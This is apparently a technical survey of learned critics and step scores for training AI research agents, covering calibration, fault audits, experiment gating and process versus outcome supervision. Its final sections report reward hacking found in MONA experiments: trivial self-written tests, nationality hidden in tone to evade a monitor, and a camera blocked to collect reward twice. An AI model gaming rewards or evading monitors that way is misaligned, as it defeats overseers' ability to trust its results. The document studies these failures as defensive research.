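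They picked 30 moments from three simulated days and had the language model propose 16 actions at each, which gave 470 distinct valid actions. Because the simulator could restart from exactly the same moment, they could try each action for five minutes, let the conventional controller run the rest of the day and calculate the actual return.

Across all 470 actions, the correlation between the critic's predictions and the actual returns was 0.9995. But among the actions at a single moment, the rank correlation averaged only 0.45. The critic ordered 69.0 per cent of pairs correctly and scored the best action highest at 7 of the 30 moments, compared with about 2 for random choice. Taking the action the critic scored highest instead of the best action lowered the return by an average of 0.30.

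The overall correlation is so high because returns differ much more between moments than between actions. Suppose the return is B + W, where B depends only on the moment and has a standard deviation of 10, while W depends on the action and has a standard deviation of 0.3. If a critic knows B exactly but replaces W with unrelated noise of the same size, its correlation with the return is

10² / (10² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.999

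Yet this critic ranks the actions at random. GRPO compares attempts that start from the same point, so B cancels out and only W matters. Similarly, a critic for research projects might predict success well because it identifies easy tasks, but be no better than chance at judging whether the agent should widen a layer or change the learning rate.

About 77 per cent of the language model's actions were unlike those on which the critic had been useful, though Shioda and colleagues don't claim that this caused the errors. Because of an early test at 10 moments, they had already decided to train on simulated returns instead. Even with these exact scores, 200 updates produced no lasting improvement. The language model couldn't reliably predict how its actions would change the temperature and air quality, so it may rarely have proposed anything worth reinforcing. The T1 researchers also found, with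 their pilot critic, that a more accurate score doesn't always help an agent.

The same audit would take far longer in research. A developer needs about 52 pairs of projects, with each pair splitting from a shared point, to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a judge that orders 69 per cent of pairs correctly from one that guesses. Even if luck never affects the results, that requires 104 full-scale runs, or 312 days on one cluster.

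A developer can find some ranking errors without any final results by showing the judge the same two options in both orders. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) did this with a small judge and pairs of English texts, each an original and a deliberately damaged copy. The judge chose the better text 81.5 per cent of the time, but its verdict was the same in both orders for only 63.0 per cent of pairs. These figures are rough because the test used only ten original texts.

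### Calibration at each length

If a developer uses a critic to decide which projects to stop, the critic's forecasts have to be accurate as probabilities. About 30 per cent of the projects given a 30 per cent chance of success should succeed, whether they have run for 5 hours or for 40.

Good calibration on average doesn't guarantee this. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), agents stated at every step how likely they were to succeed. These forecasts are the agents' own, but an outside judge's can be tested the same way. The table gives the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

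| Agent | Task | Step limit | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Answering questions by search | 6 | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same questions | 6 | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Simulated household tasks | 50 | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Simulated household tasks | 50 | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were much too confident late in their attempts, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. For Qwen2.5-32B, the early and late errors partly cancel in the average. A single correction fitted to all of Qwen's forecasts reduced its overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left its late overconfidence almost unchanged.

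One likely reason is that attempts often run long because they are going badly. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77 per cent of the attempts that ended after three steps, but in only 13 per cent of those that reached the six-step limit. A forecast of success has to fall as an attempt continues, or it becomes too high. The developer could fit a separate correction for each length, but would need enough finished projects of every length.

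Lin and colleagues prove that even when scores for single steps are calibrated, multiplying them can give the wrong probability for the whole attempt. Suppose a judge gives each of a project's 40 experiments a 95 per cent chance of being sound, and 95 per cent of experiments are indeed sound. If faults are independent, 13 per cent of projects have no faulty experiments. If a project's experiments only fail all together, from a shared cause such as a corrupted data file, 95 per cent of projects have none. If every project has exactly two faulty experiments, no project is free of them. The step scores are equally well calibrated in all three cases.

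### Calibration on the current policy's work

Calibration can also fail because the policy changes, as agreement with the outside panel did for the frozen image judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, propose a reward that is meant to remain calibrated during training. Their judge, a language model with 26 billion parameters, reads an answer to a mathematics problem and assigns a probability p to the option "correct" without writing anything. They ask the question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and average the results. Then they adjust the average with

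r = σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and didn't change them during training. With their values, a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71.

They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with this reward for 100 updates and compared the reward with others on 500 test problems.

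| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge with the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

On the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the calibrated judge had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. It's unclear whether this led to a better policy, since the 1.3-point difference in accuracy has a confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same question, and the adjustment can't change how those answers rank, since r always rises with p. Calibration is more useful for comparing scores across questions or deciding when to stop.

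The calibration didn't hold on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the model usually failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17 per cent were. Of the answers used to fit the adjustment, 36 per cent were correct, and a drop in that share would produce this kind of error. If the judge separates right from wrong answers equally well in both groups, a score of 0.80 should be lowered to about 0.59 on the hard problems. Open research has the same difficulty, because success is usually much rarer there than in the tasks with known answers that developers use for calibration.

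The proposed solution is to collect about a hundred new labels from the hard problems. For programming, a hundred new labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. In the 48-hour project, collecting that many would take 300 days of full-scale runs on one cluster, and the policy would have changed by then. The evidence for the method also comes only from mathematics, with one training run per reward. The judge was about 15 times as large as the policy and came from the researchers' own company.

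### Faults that leave the result unchanged

An agent can reach a good result by an unacceptable route. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that refunds the right amount without checking whether the customer is eligible. The customer gets the same reply whether or not the agent checks. Mohammadi wrote a script that handles such requests correctly, then copied its runs and introduced one fault into each copy. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged.

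A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the runs with these four faults. It seemed to detect many of them, but it flagged the correct originals just as often, because the text it read was identical. Mohammadi therefore measures

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

For these four faults, Δ was 0. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. But it was poor at checking the reply itself, catching only 18 per cent of the cases in which the agent had added an invented promise. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged 99 per cent of all faulty runs but also every correct run, so its high detection rate did not show that it could tell them apart.

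This kind of test suits research because it needs no full-scale runs. A developer could take the log of a sound project and alter a copy so that the agent chooses its design using the test images, leaving the final report unchanged. A judge that flags the copy but not the original has detected the fault. However, planted faults may be easier to find than an agent's own, which usually also affect later steps. Mohammadi calculated Δ only for planted faults and tested only two language models as judges.

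### How many flags are right

A judge can flag most of the wrong steps and still be mistaken about most of the steps it flags. Suppose 5 per cent of steps are wrong, and a judge flags 90 per cent of the wrong steps and 10 per cent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 45 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 good ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32 per cent, are correct.

If the developer had tested the same judge on equal numbers of good and bad steps, 90 per cent of its flags would have been right. For 90 per cent to be right when only 5 per cent of steps are wrong, the judge could flag no more than about 0.5 per cent of good steps. To be 95 per cent confident of this, a developer would have to test the judge on about 570 good steps without a false alarm. Mohammadi's 100 correct runs were too few to establish such a low rate. If 5 per cent of real runs were faulty, anywhere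 from 55 to 100 per cent of the step-checking judge's flags could be right.

### Using a score despite its errors

Even the judge with mostly wrong flags could be useful in training, because it flags a wrong step nine times as often as a good one. Write w = 1 for a wrong step and w = 0 for a good one. The probability of a flag is then

0.1 + 0.8w

If every flag carries the same penalty, the 0.1 applies to all options at a given step and cancels when the trainer compares them. On average, the agent gets the same training signal as from a perfect judge, at 80 per cent of the strength. Random errors also add noise, so the agent can lose more than 20 per cent of its gain. When Yuan and colleagues randomly swapped 20 per cent of the rewards in Sokoban, 60 per cent of the signal should have remained, but the agent kept only about half of its gain.

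This argument requires the error rates to be the same for every kind of step. If the judge flags 30 per cent of sound unusual experiments and 10 per cent of sound routine ones, unusual experiments would be flagged more than twice as often, even if they are no more likely to be wrong. Training would then discourage unusual experiments, which open-ended research needs. A developer therefore has to measure the error rates for different kinds of steps, and keep measuring them as the policy changes.

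Limiting the weight of the scores gives some protection against unmeasured errors. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the step scores can add between 0 and 0.1 to an attempt. However wrong the scores are, the policy with the highest total reward then has a success rate at most 10 percentage points below the best possible one, because the step scores can't make up for a larger gap. But if the best possible agent succeeds in only 1 of 15 projects, a loss of 10 points could remove all its successes. The limit would have to be much lower, which would also reduce the scores' influence when they are right. Singh and colleagues found that gradient tests may not reveal that a weight is too high.

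Yue and colleagues limit the influence of their intermediate scores in two ways. They weight the final outcome, the plans and the formatting 4:2:1, and they give the agent credit for a plan only if the judge gives its final answer a positive score. Without the second condition, the success rate on their main benchmark fell from 49.7 to 40.6 per cent, apparently because the agent earned credit for consistent plans that left out necessary tools. However, if the judge gives a bad answer a positive score, the agent can also earn credit for the plan behind it.

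## Using a learned critic to save costly verification

The film-editing project faded out its step scores on a schedule, and MIRA used its critic almost only as a baseline. Both limited the weight of learned scores, but they applied the same caution to every score. A developer can instead decide case by case, accepting the critic's prediction when its confidence is high and running a real test when it is low. In the designs below, the critic's predictions determine which experiments are run, so its mistakes also affect which results the developer sees.

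### The loop

These critics forecast the result of one proposed experiment instead of the whole project. The full procedure has five steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent suggests several changes to the current solution.
2. **Predict.** The critic forecasts the result of each change and gives its confidence.
3. **Route.** If the confidence is above a threshold, the forecast stands. Otherwise the idea goes to a real test.
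4. **Verify.** The developer runs those tests and records the results.
5. **Update.** The trainer uses the new results to improve the critic, and the agent proposes again.

In a search, the agent drops the ideas that the critic confidently rejects. In training, the confident forecast becomes the reward.

The threshold should depend on how much time a mistake would waste. If a test takes 3 days and acting on a wrong forecast wastes 15, the test is worthwhile when the forecast has more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. This calculation assumes that the critic's confidence is calibrated on the current agent's ideas.

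*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind. It uses a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 497,000 runs to predict what a machine-learning program would print, including errors and its validation score. The agent runs the program if the probability the model assigns to its predicted outcome, either a clean run or a particular error, is below a threshold. The threshold is lower for predicted successes because those runs take the longest, so skipping them saves the most time. Across five search methods, the gate cut real execution time by 30 to 40 per cent, while average results changed by between −0.9 and +4.7 points. In a separate test, it used 19 per cent less execution time than a gate that skipped runs at random, with similar final results.

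The model's predictions matched the real output for 77.9 per cent of new programs on tasks it had trained on, but for only 53.3 per cent on three unfamiliar tasks. A research agent would often be working on unfamiliar tasks.

These systems usually verify a solution by its validation score, which is itself a proxy for the final test result. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that validation scores identified the solution with the better final test result in only 72.2 per cent of pairs. A language model that read the code and a description of the data, without running anything, chose correctly in 61.5 per cent.

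### Training a critic on past experiments

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning solution would improve it, make no difference or make it worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed and implemented the changes, and running them produced about 28,000 labelled pairs of old and new solutions. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, on about 11,000 of Gemini's written critiques that reached the right verdict. They then trained the models with GRPO on another 15,500 pairs, rewarding verdicts that matched the measured outcome.

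On about 1,500 held-out pairs, the two critics chose correctly among the three outcomes 60.7 and 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent for Gemini. Part of this lead comes from the choice of test pairs. The researchers sorted the pairs by how much help Gemini had needed to reach the right verdict, then took roughly equal numbers from three groups. The easiest group made up 44 per cent of the original pool but only a third of the test. Weighting the groups by their original shares gives about 51 per cent for Gemini and 63 and 64 per cent for the critics.

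Always guessing "improve" would have been right for 58.4 per cent of the fine-tuning pairs, and the critics beat that figure by only 2 to 5 points. They did better on the simpler question of whether a change helps at all, answering 66.7 and 68.5 per cent correctly. Improvements were common partly because the researchers had dropped starting solutions for which fewer than three changes helped, so the critics may do worse where success is rare.

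The form of the critic's reasoning also mattered. The main critics compare the two solutions on a fixed list of criteria for the task, then decide how much weight each criterion deserves. After fine-tuning, a 9-billion-parameter critic scored 55.6 per cent with criteria and 54.6 per cent when it reasoned freely. GRPO then raised the score with criteria to 60.7 per cent and lowered the free-form score to 40.3 per cent. The free-form critic's analyses became shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts, although its rewards came from real experiments. A critic can often earn the reward without good reasons because there are only three possible verdicts.

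Newer general-purpose models may not need this special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to forecast the effects of 269 ideas. The models correctly predicted whether the result would improve or worsen for 69 per cent (Kimi K3) to 82 per cent (Claude Opus 5.5) of the ideas. These figures aren't comparable with the critics' accuracy, because the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the result worse. Even Opus 5.5's forecasts explained only about half of the variation in outcomes. Under a simple statistical model that assumes normal distributions, picking the idea it forecast to do best would yield about 70 per cent of the gain from picking the best one.

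### Choosing which ideas to test

Bai and colleagues first used their critics in a search. In each round, Gemini proposed 16 ideas, the critic wrote 16 critiques of each, and only the idea with the best average verdict went to a real test. Every method had 30 tests per task. The table gives average benchmark scores for 29 tasks in 11 domains, and shows the language-model domain separately.

| Screening by | All 11 domains | Language models | The other 10 domains |
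|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 38.77 | 18.04 | 40.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.85 | 18.85 | 41.95 |
| Untrained 9B model | 39.22 | 32.48 | 39.89 |
| Trained 9B critic | 41.51 | 32.57 | 42.40 |
| Untrained 35B model | 39.25 | 32.54 | 39.92 |
| Trained 35B critic | 41.38 | 31.47 | 42.37 |

The largest gain in any domain was in language models, where the score rose from 18.04 to 32.57. The untrained 9B model achieved almost the same score, so the critic's training can't explain the gain. Screening in general doesn't explain it either, because screening with Gemini barely improved on no screening. The four Qwen models may share a preference that happened to suit the three tasks in this domain.

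In the other ten domains, the 9B critic's advantage over no screening falls from 2.7 points to 1.6, and its advantage over Gemini falls from 1.7 to 0.5. Training still appears to help, since the untrained model scored 2.5 points below the trained one. But the untrained model did about a point worse than no screening, so part of that gain only offsets the harm done by a poor screener. Bai and colleagues give no error margins for these averages.

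A small experiment can help where a forecast isn't enough. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had an agent generate 15 candidates at each step and run one in full. Choosing at random gave an average score of 0.684 on a set of 20 research tasks, where 1 is the best published result. A language model's choice raised the score to 0.711, and allowing the model to run small pilot experiments for most kinds of step raised it to 0.729. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score gave 0.748. Forecasts alone achieved about 40 per cent of the gain from running every candidate, and pilots about 70 per cent. A pilot can still mislead, as the miniature did in the 48-hour project.

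### Replacing some real rewards with forecasts

A search can only choose among the ideas the agent proposes, so Bai and colleagues also used their critics to train models to propose better ones. Each update used 256 ideas, with a reward of +1 for an improvement and −1 for anything else. The critic wrote 16 critiques of each idea. If at least 13 gave the same verdict, that verdict set the reward. Otherwise the idea went to a real test.

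The trainers had a budget of 10,000 tests. Testing every idea used it up after about 40 updates. With the critic, only 36.3 per cent of ideas needed a test, so the same budget lasted about 110 updates.

| Model trained to propose ideas | Before training | Every idea tested | Critic and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | 18.75 | 19.57 | 25.21 |
| Qwen 35B | 18.67 | 19.29 | 24.55 |

Each model did better in 7 of the 11 domains when trained with the critic than when every idea was tested. The 9B model gained most in forecasting, where its score rose from 11.93 to 30.97, but the 35B model scored slightly lower there with the critic. Because the methods had equal numbers of tests rather than equal numbers of updates, the comparison shows that making more updates with some forecast rewards can be a good use of a limited number of tests, but not that a forecast is as good as a test. The saving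 also doesn't account for running the critic, which wrote about 450,000 critiques during the longer training.

The routing rule depends on whether disagreement reveals mistakes. On the static benchmark, it caught about 70 per cent of the critic's errors while sending about 30 per cent of ideas to a test. These figures are hard to reconcile with the critics' accuracy, because if 37 to 39 per cent of verdicts are wrong, the critic would have to have misjudged around nine in ten of the tested ideas. A majority of 16 critiques may be more accurate than a single one, which could explain the mismatch. The trainers didn't test any confident verdicts during training, so nobody knows how many were wrong.

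If a critic always underrates a certain kind of idea, all 16 critiques will share the bias and the rule will treat the verdict as safe. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested agreement among ten samples as a measure of confidence in agents' answers. The tenth of answers with the highest agreement was 87 per cent correct, while the tenth ranked highest by the paper's own method of estimating confidence was 98 per cent correct.

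The rule also allows over-optimization. A test corrects the reward when the critic overrates an idea with low confidence, but an idea it overrates with high confidence gets +1 without a test, so training can make such ideas more common. The share of ideas that need tests would then fall, which could look like progress. If all 16 ideas from one starting solution got +1, the trainers also made one of them the next starting solution, even if only the critic had approved it.

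Bai and colleagues looked for this problem indirectly by training the 35B model on the critic's verdicts alone, for up to 160 updates. Performance generally rose on both tasks they examined, with no sign of the late decline that Gao and colleagues found in their over-optimization experiments. But both tasks had supplied training data for the critic, so it was judging fairly familiar work. The result doesn't show how long training could continue safely on unfamiliar research.

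### The ideas that nobody tests

Suppose an agent proposes 100 ideas, of which 10 are good. The critic passes 60 per cent of the good ideas and 20 per cent of the bad ones.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed and tested | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Rejected | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| **All ideas** | **10** | **90** | **100** |

The critic cuts the number of tests from 100 to 24 and raises the share that find a good idea from 10 to 25 per cent. If each test takes three days on a single cluster, the work takes 72 days instead of 300, but four of the ten good ideas are missed.

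Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the supply of ideas. If proposing more takes almost no time or money, the developer could screen about 417 ideas, run 100 tests and find 25 good ideas, compared with 10 from 100 tests without a critic. If the agent has only the 100 ideas, the developer loses four discoveries to save 76 tests.

Good ideas may be much rarer than one in ten. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites the DeepScientist project, in which about 5,000 ideas led to 21 scientific innovations. If those were the only good ideas, the critic in the example would pass about 13 of them and nearly 1,000 bad ones. Finding a good idea would take about 80 tests on average, instead of 240 without the critic, but most tests would still fail.

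The developer in the example sees only the results of the 24 tests. Six successes are equally consistent with a critic that missed no good ideas, four or twenty. The developer can learn from these results how often the critic was wrong about the ideas it passed, but not how often it was wrong about the ideas it rejected.

This is most harmful when the lost ideas have something in common. Suppose eight of the ten good ideas are routine improvements and two are unusual. A critic that passes six of the routine ones and neither of the unusual ones still passes 60 per cent of the good ideas. Every success the developer sees will be routine, which may seem to confirm the critic's preference for routine ideas.

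Forecasts may also fail to single out exceptional ideas. All five models that Bansal and colleagues tested underestimated the size of large effects. For an improvement of two standard deviations, the best model predicted only about 1.2 on average. A careful forecaster with incomplete information should make moderate predictions, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But it can make an exceptional idea look like a fairly good one, and testing only the top-ranked idea may then miss it.

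Ko and colleagues reduce this risk when they choose between candidate programs. One of their search methods gives a bonus to programs for which the model's predictions are uncertain. In a separate comparison, this method averaged 45.4 with the bonus and 38.6 without it. Their agent also always runs a program that the model predicts will set a new record, so a program can't become the final submission on the basis of a wrong prediction alone. Wrongly rejected programs have no equivalent protection. The agent never runs a program that the model predicts will exceed the time limit, although the model predicts this outcome least accurately.

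### Learning from the agent's own results

Each real test also provides a new label, so the critic can learn as the search continues. Bai and colleagues tried this on four tasks without running any extra tests. Their first method used GRPO and rewarded the critic for each verdict that matched a new result. Their second method, self-distillation, used two copies of the critic. One copy was given the measured scores, and the other learned to match the first copy's word choices while writing a critique without the scores.

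| Critic | No updates | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 54.2 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| 35B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 57.5 |

These figures are averages over the four tasks. Self-distillation improved the search in all eight combinations of task and critic, while GRPO did so in only four. However, one task accounts for about 70 per cent of the 35B critic's gain. A similar method had brought no improvement in film editing.

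Bai and colleagues suggest two reasons for GRPO's weaker results. First, GRPO learns nothing when the 16 verdicts on an idea are all right or all wrong. Second, improvements become rarer as the solution gets better, so a critic can raise its accuracy by predicting failure more often, without getting better at choosing between ideas.

Self-distillation carries a different risk, because a model that has been given the result can produce a convincing but unfounded explanation for it. In one case, the informed copy attributed an improvement to how two techniques for compressing a language model interacted. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the explanation was correct.

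In both methods, the new labels come only from ideas that the critic ranked highest, so it can't learn which ideas it underrated. In the example with 100 ideas, the critic could retrain on all 24 results and still reject every unusual idea, because none of the 24 was unusual.

Bai and colleagues also did not run the whole five-step loop in one experiment. They updated the critic during the searches, where it ranked ideas without a confidence threshold, but kept it fixed during training, where they routed ideas by confidence.

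### Testing some rejected ideas at random

Ding and colleagues observe that learned models that replace scientific simulations shift the burden of verification rather than removing it. In this loop, the critic still needs to be verified. A developer can do this by changing the third step to also send a small random share of rejected ideas to a real test.

Suppose the developer tests 8 of the 76 rejected ideas. Each tested idea represents 9.5 rejected ones, so if one is good, the developer would estimate that the critic missed about 9 or 10 good ideas. With only 8 tests, this estimate is very rough. The critic actually missed four, and there is a 63 per cent chance that none of them is among the 8.

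The extra tests raise the total from 24 to 32, or from 72 to 96 days on one cluster, which is still far below 300. The developer can combine results from several batches of ideas. If none of 59 randomly tested rejected ideas is good, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of rejected ideas are good. These tests take 177 days. Measuring a rate near 5 per cent to within about 2.5 percentage points takes roughly 300 tests, or 900 days. With tests this slow, the developer can use random checks to detect whether a critic rejects a large share of good ideas, but not to detect small changes in its accuracy.

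Where tests are less expensive, random checks use relatively little of the budget. In the policy training by Bai and colleagues, randomly testing 5 per cent of confident verdicts would have added about 8 tests to the 93 in each update. The budget would have lasted about 99 updates instead of 108 and included about 800 random checks. If 15 per cent of confident verdicts were wrong, the estimate of that share would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The developer would also see whether the share rose as training continued.

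The same checks can correct the rewards. Let c be the critic's confident verdict and y the real result, each +1 or −1, and let q be the probability of a random test. The trainer gives the reward c if there is no test, and otherwise

c + (y − c)/q

The average reward is then c + q × (y − c)/q = y, however wrong the critic is. As with a baseline, the critic's errors add noise without changing the average. The noise can be considerable. If the critic wrongly rejects a good idea and q is 0.1, the reward is −1 nine times out of ten and +19 the tenth time, which averages to the correct value of +1. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would partly undo this correction.)

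A developer who is worried about missing good but unusual ideas can test more of the unusual ones. Suppose 10 of the 76 rejected ideas are unusual, including two of the four good ones. Choosing 8 ideas at random has a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one of those two. If the developer reserves 4 of the 8 tests for unusual ideas, the chance rises to 67 per cent. The developer needs a way to recognize unusual ideas, such as measuring how little they resemble the critic's training examples. When the developer retrains the critic on the results, each tested idea should count in proportion to the number of rejected ideas it represents. Otherwise, unusual ideas will be overrepresented in the training data.

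A single test can still underrate an idea that needs further work. Foster and colleagues therefore judged each candidate by the best result among all the solutions later developed from it. They acknowledge that this measure is also biased, because the search had spent more effort on candidates that did well early. To measure what a rejected idea could have become, a developer would have to let the agent continue from it for several experiments, so each random check would require several tests instead of one.

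## The safety debate over supervising process or outcomes

Some AI safety researchers question whether a learned score should be judged by how well it matches the final result. They want developers to reward a system for working in ways that people understand and endorse (process supervision) instead of for its results (outcome supervision). They fear that rewarding results may teach a very capable system to make its results look good by means that nobody intended or noticed.

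Process supervision differs from dense feedback. The Monte Carlo scores in *PRInTS* are dense, but they supervise outcomes, because they depend on how often continuations reach the right answer. A reviewer who grades only the methods of a finished project supervises the process, but gives feedback only at the end.

### The case for supervising the process

Ought, an organization building an AI research assistant called Elicit, made two main arguments for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). One is that many important tasks have no outcome to train on. Nobody can wait 30 years to score a forecast, and theoretical research and government policy have similar problems. But people sometimes trust work before they see its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. (They had also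 tested many of the parts, so even this example relies partly on outcomes.)

To supervise a long task by process rather than outcome, developers have to split it into short steps that people can judge separately. For example, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements could define the question, search for studies, discard those with weak designs or very different patients, and combine the rest. A reviewer can check each step without waiting to see whether the supplements help.

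Ought also argues that AI systems can game outcome measures, which usually show only whether things seem good. As systems become more capable, it may become easier for them to raise the measurement by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing what people wanted.

Ought concedes that training a whole system on one measure will almost always improve that measure, and that this approach replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. It hopes process-based systems could resist the pressure to train this way by rejecting changes that make their parts harder to understand. A commenter on the post doubted that the people running such a system would build in this rule, since they would also want better results. DeepSeek later trained R1 on final answers, which suggests that the pressure is real.

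OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) offered a more hopeful answer. Safety methods often reduce performance, and researchers call this reduction an alignment tax. OpenAI argued that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and can follow, and that it also performed better in mathematics, which made the tax negative. The evidence came from the experiment by Lightman and colleagues, which tested how well a step judge selects finished solutions. It didn't test how a model behaves after long training on the judge's scores. OpenAI said it didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics, and later comparisons have been mixed.

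### Rewarding each step for its promise

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned process supervision into a specific training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, either a person or a model, judges how useful each step is likely to be for the rest of the task. The agent receives this approval immediately, and training never passes later rewards back to the step.

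Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses action aₜ in state sₜ to maximize the expected value of

r(sₜ, aₜ) + γr(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

MONA instead maximizes

r(sₜ, aₜ) + A(sₜ, aₜ)

where A is the overseer's approval. This amounts to setting γ to 0, as Yuan and colleagues did for their puzzles, and letting the overseer supply the foresight.

Suppose the agent in the 48-hour project could choose the images for its own final test. A random selection gets an approval of 0.5 and leads to a final score of 0.6. A selection that includes near-copies of the training images looks slightly odd and gets an approval of 0.4, but leads to a final score of 0.9. With no discounting, ordinary training adds the two rewards and favors the near-copies, by 1.3 to 1.1. MONA compares only the approvals and favors the random selection, by 0.5 to 0.4. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the trick,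 as long as nothing about the near-copies earns extra approval.

MONA therefore has almost the opposite aim to potential-based shaping. Shaping leaves the best policy for the final reward unchanged, so if that policy manipulates the test, shaping preserves the manipulation. MONA deliberately lets the overseer's judgement change which policy is best. It also stops small scores from accumulating, so the 20 needless checks no longer earn a total of 2. For the agent to favour another check at any step, the overseer would have to prefer it over working on the design.

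Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering difficult cases. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests that almost any code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on hidden tests.

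In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh teacher than for an English one. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and its score was about the best possible without that information.

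The monitor seems to have contributed little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the model with ordinary training still hid the information in its tone. MONA's benefit in this setting probably came from cutting the link between the rewriting step and the later decision.

In the third setting, an agent pushes a box into a hole on a simple grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

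These experiments support the basic idea, but both language-model settings had only two steps. None of them resembles a research task in which an agent runs 40 experiments and has to respond to surprising results.

### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA can only teach long-term plans that the overseer recognizes as promising. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. A research agent might need to accept worse results for ten experiments before an unusual design works, and MONA would discourage this unless the overseer understood why it was worthwhile.

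The loss is clearest where the final reward is reliable, as in Go, whose rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be faulty, a high score from a strategy that nobody understands could reflect either a discovery or an exploit. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, whose exploits people can usually detect and correct.

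In the grid, the researchers also varied the quality of the approval's foresight by adding noise. An agent that looked only one step ahead solved the task when the approval was accurate. With noisy approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to succeed, but planning too far brought the cheating back. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate planning distance gave good results without cheating. The researchers could find that distance because they knew what cheating looked like, which developers of a research agent may not.

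Showing the overseer what happens next can improve its foresight, but it can also weaken MONA's protection. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task after each rewritten application, then used its result as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, and the frozen model detected the hint. Monte Carlo continuations produce step scores in much the same way, so a developer who uses them loses most of MONA's protection. A critic trained on past returns could have the same problem, because it can learn to assign a high value to the first step of a successful exploit.

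Better predictions can also make the approval less safe. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a loan application would do, traders might spot the hidden nationality and predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the exploit without understanding it. Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer for the overseer to judge why a step should help, without seeing what the agent does afterwards.

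### When the overseer is wrong

MONA doesn't address faults within a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected outputs. An agent could also win approval with a misleading explanation of its plan. Shorter steps may be easier to judge, but the overseer sees less of the project in each one.

A judge can also mislead an agent when each turn receives only its own step score. In the film-editing experiment, for example, the agent learned to keep exploring instead of finishing. The trainer also used a final reward, so this wasn't a test of MONA, but a MONA agent with the same judge could learn the same habit.

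*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human approval has a related weakness, because it leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose that out of 100 reports, 60 are sound, 30 contain an obvious error and 10 contain a subtle one. Reviewers approve all the sound reports, 10 per cent of those with obvious errors and 80 per cent of those with subtle ones. If training makes each kind of report more common in proportion to its approval rate, the next 100 will include about 85 sound reports, 4 with obvious errors and 11 with subtle ones. More of the reports are now sound, but reviewers catch only 39 per cent of the faulty ones, down from 73 per cent.

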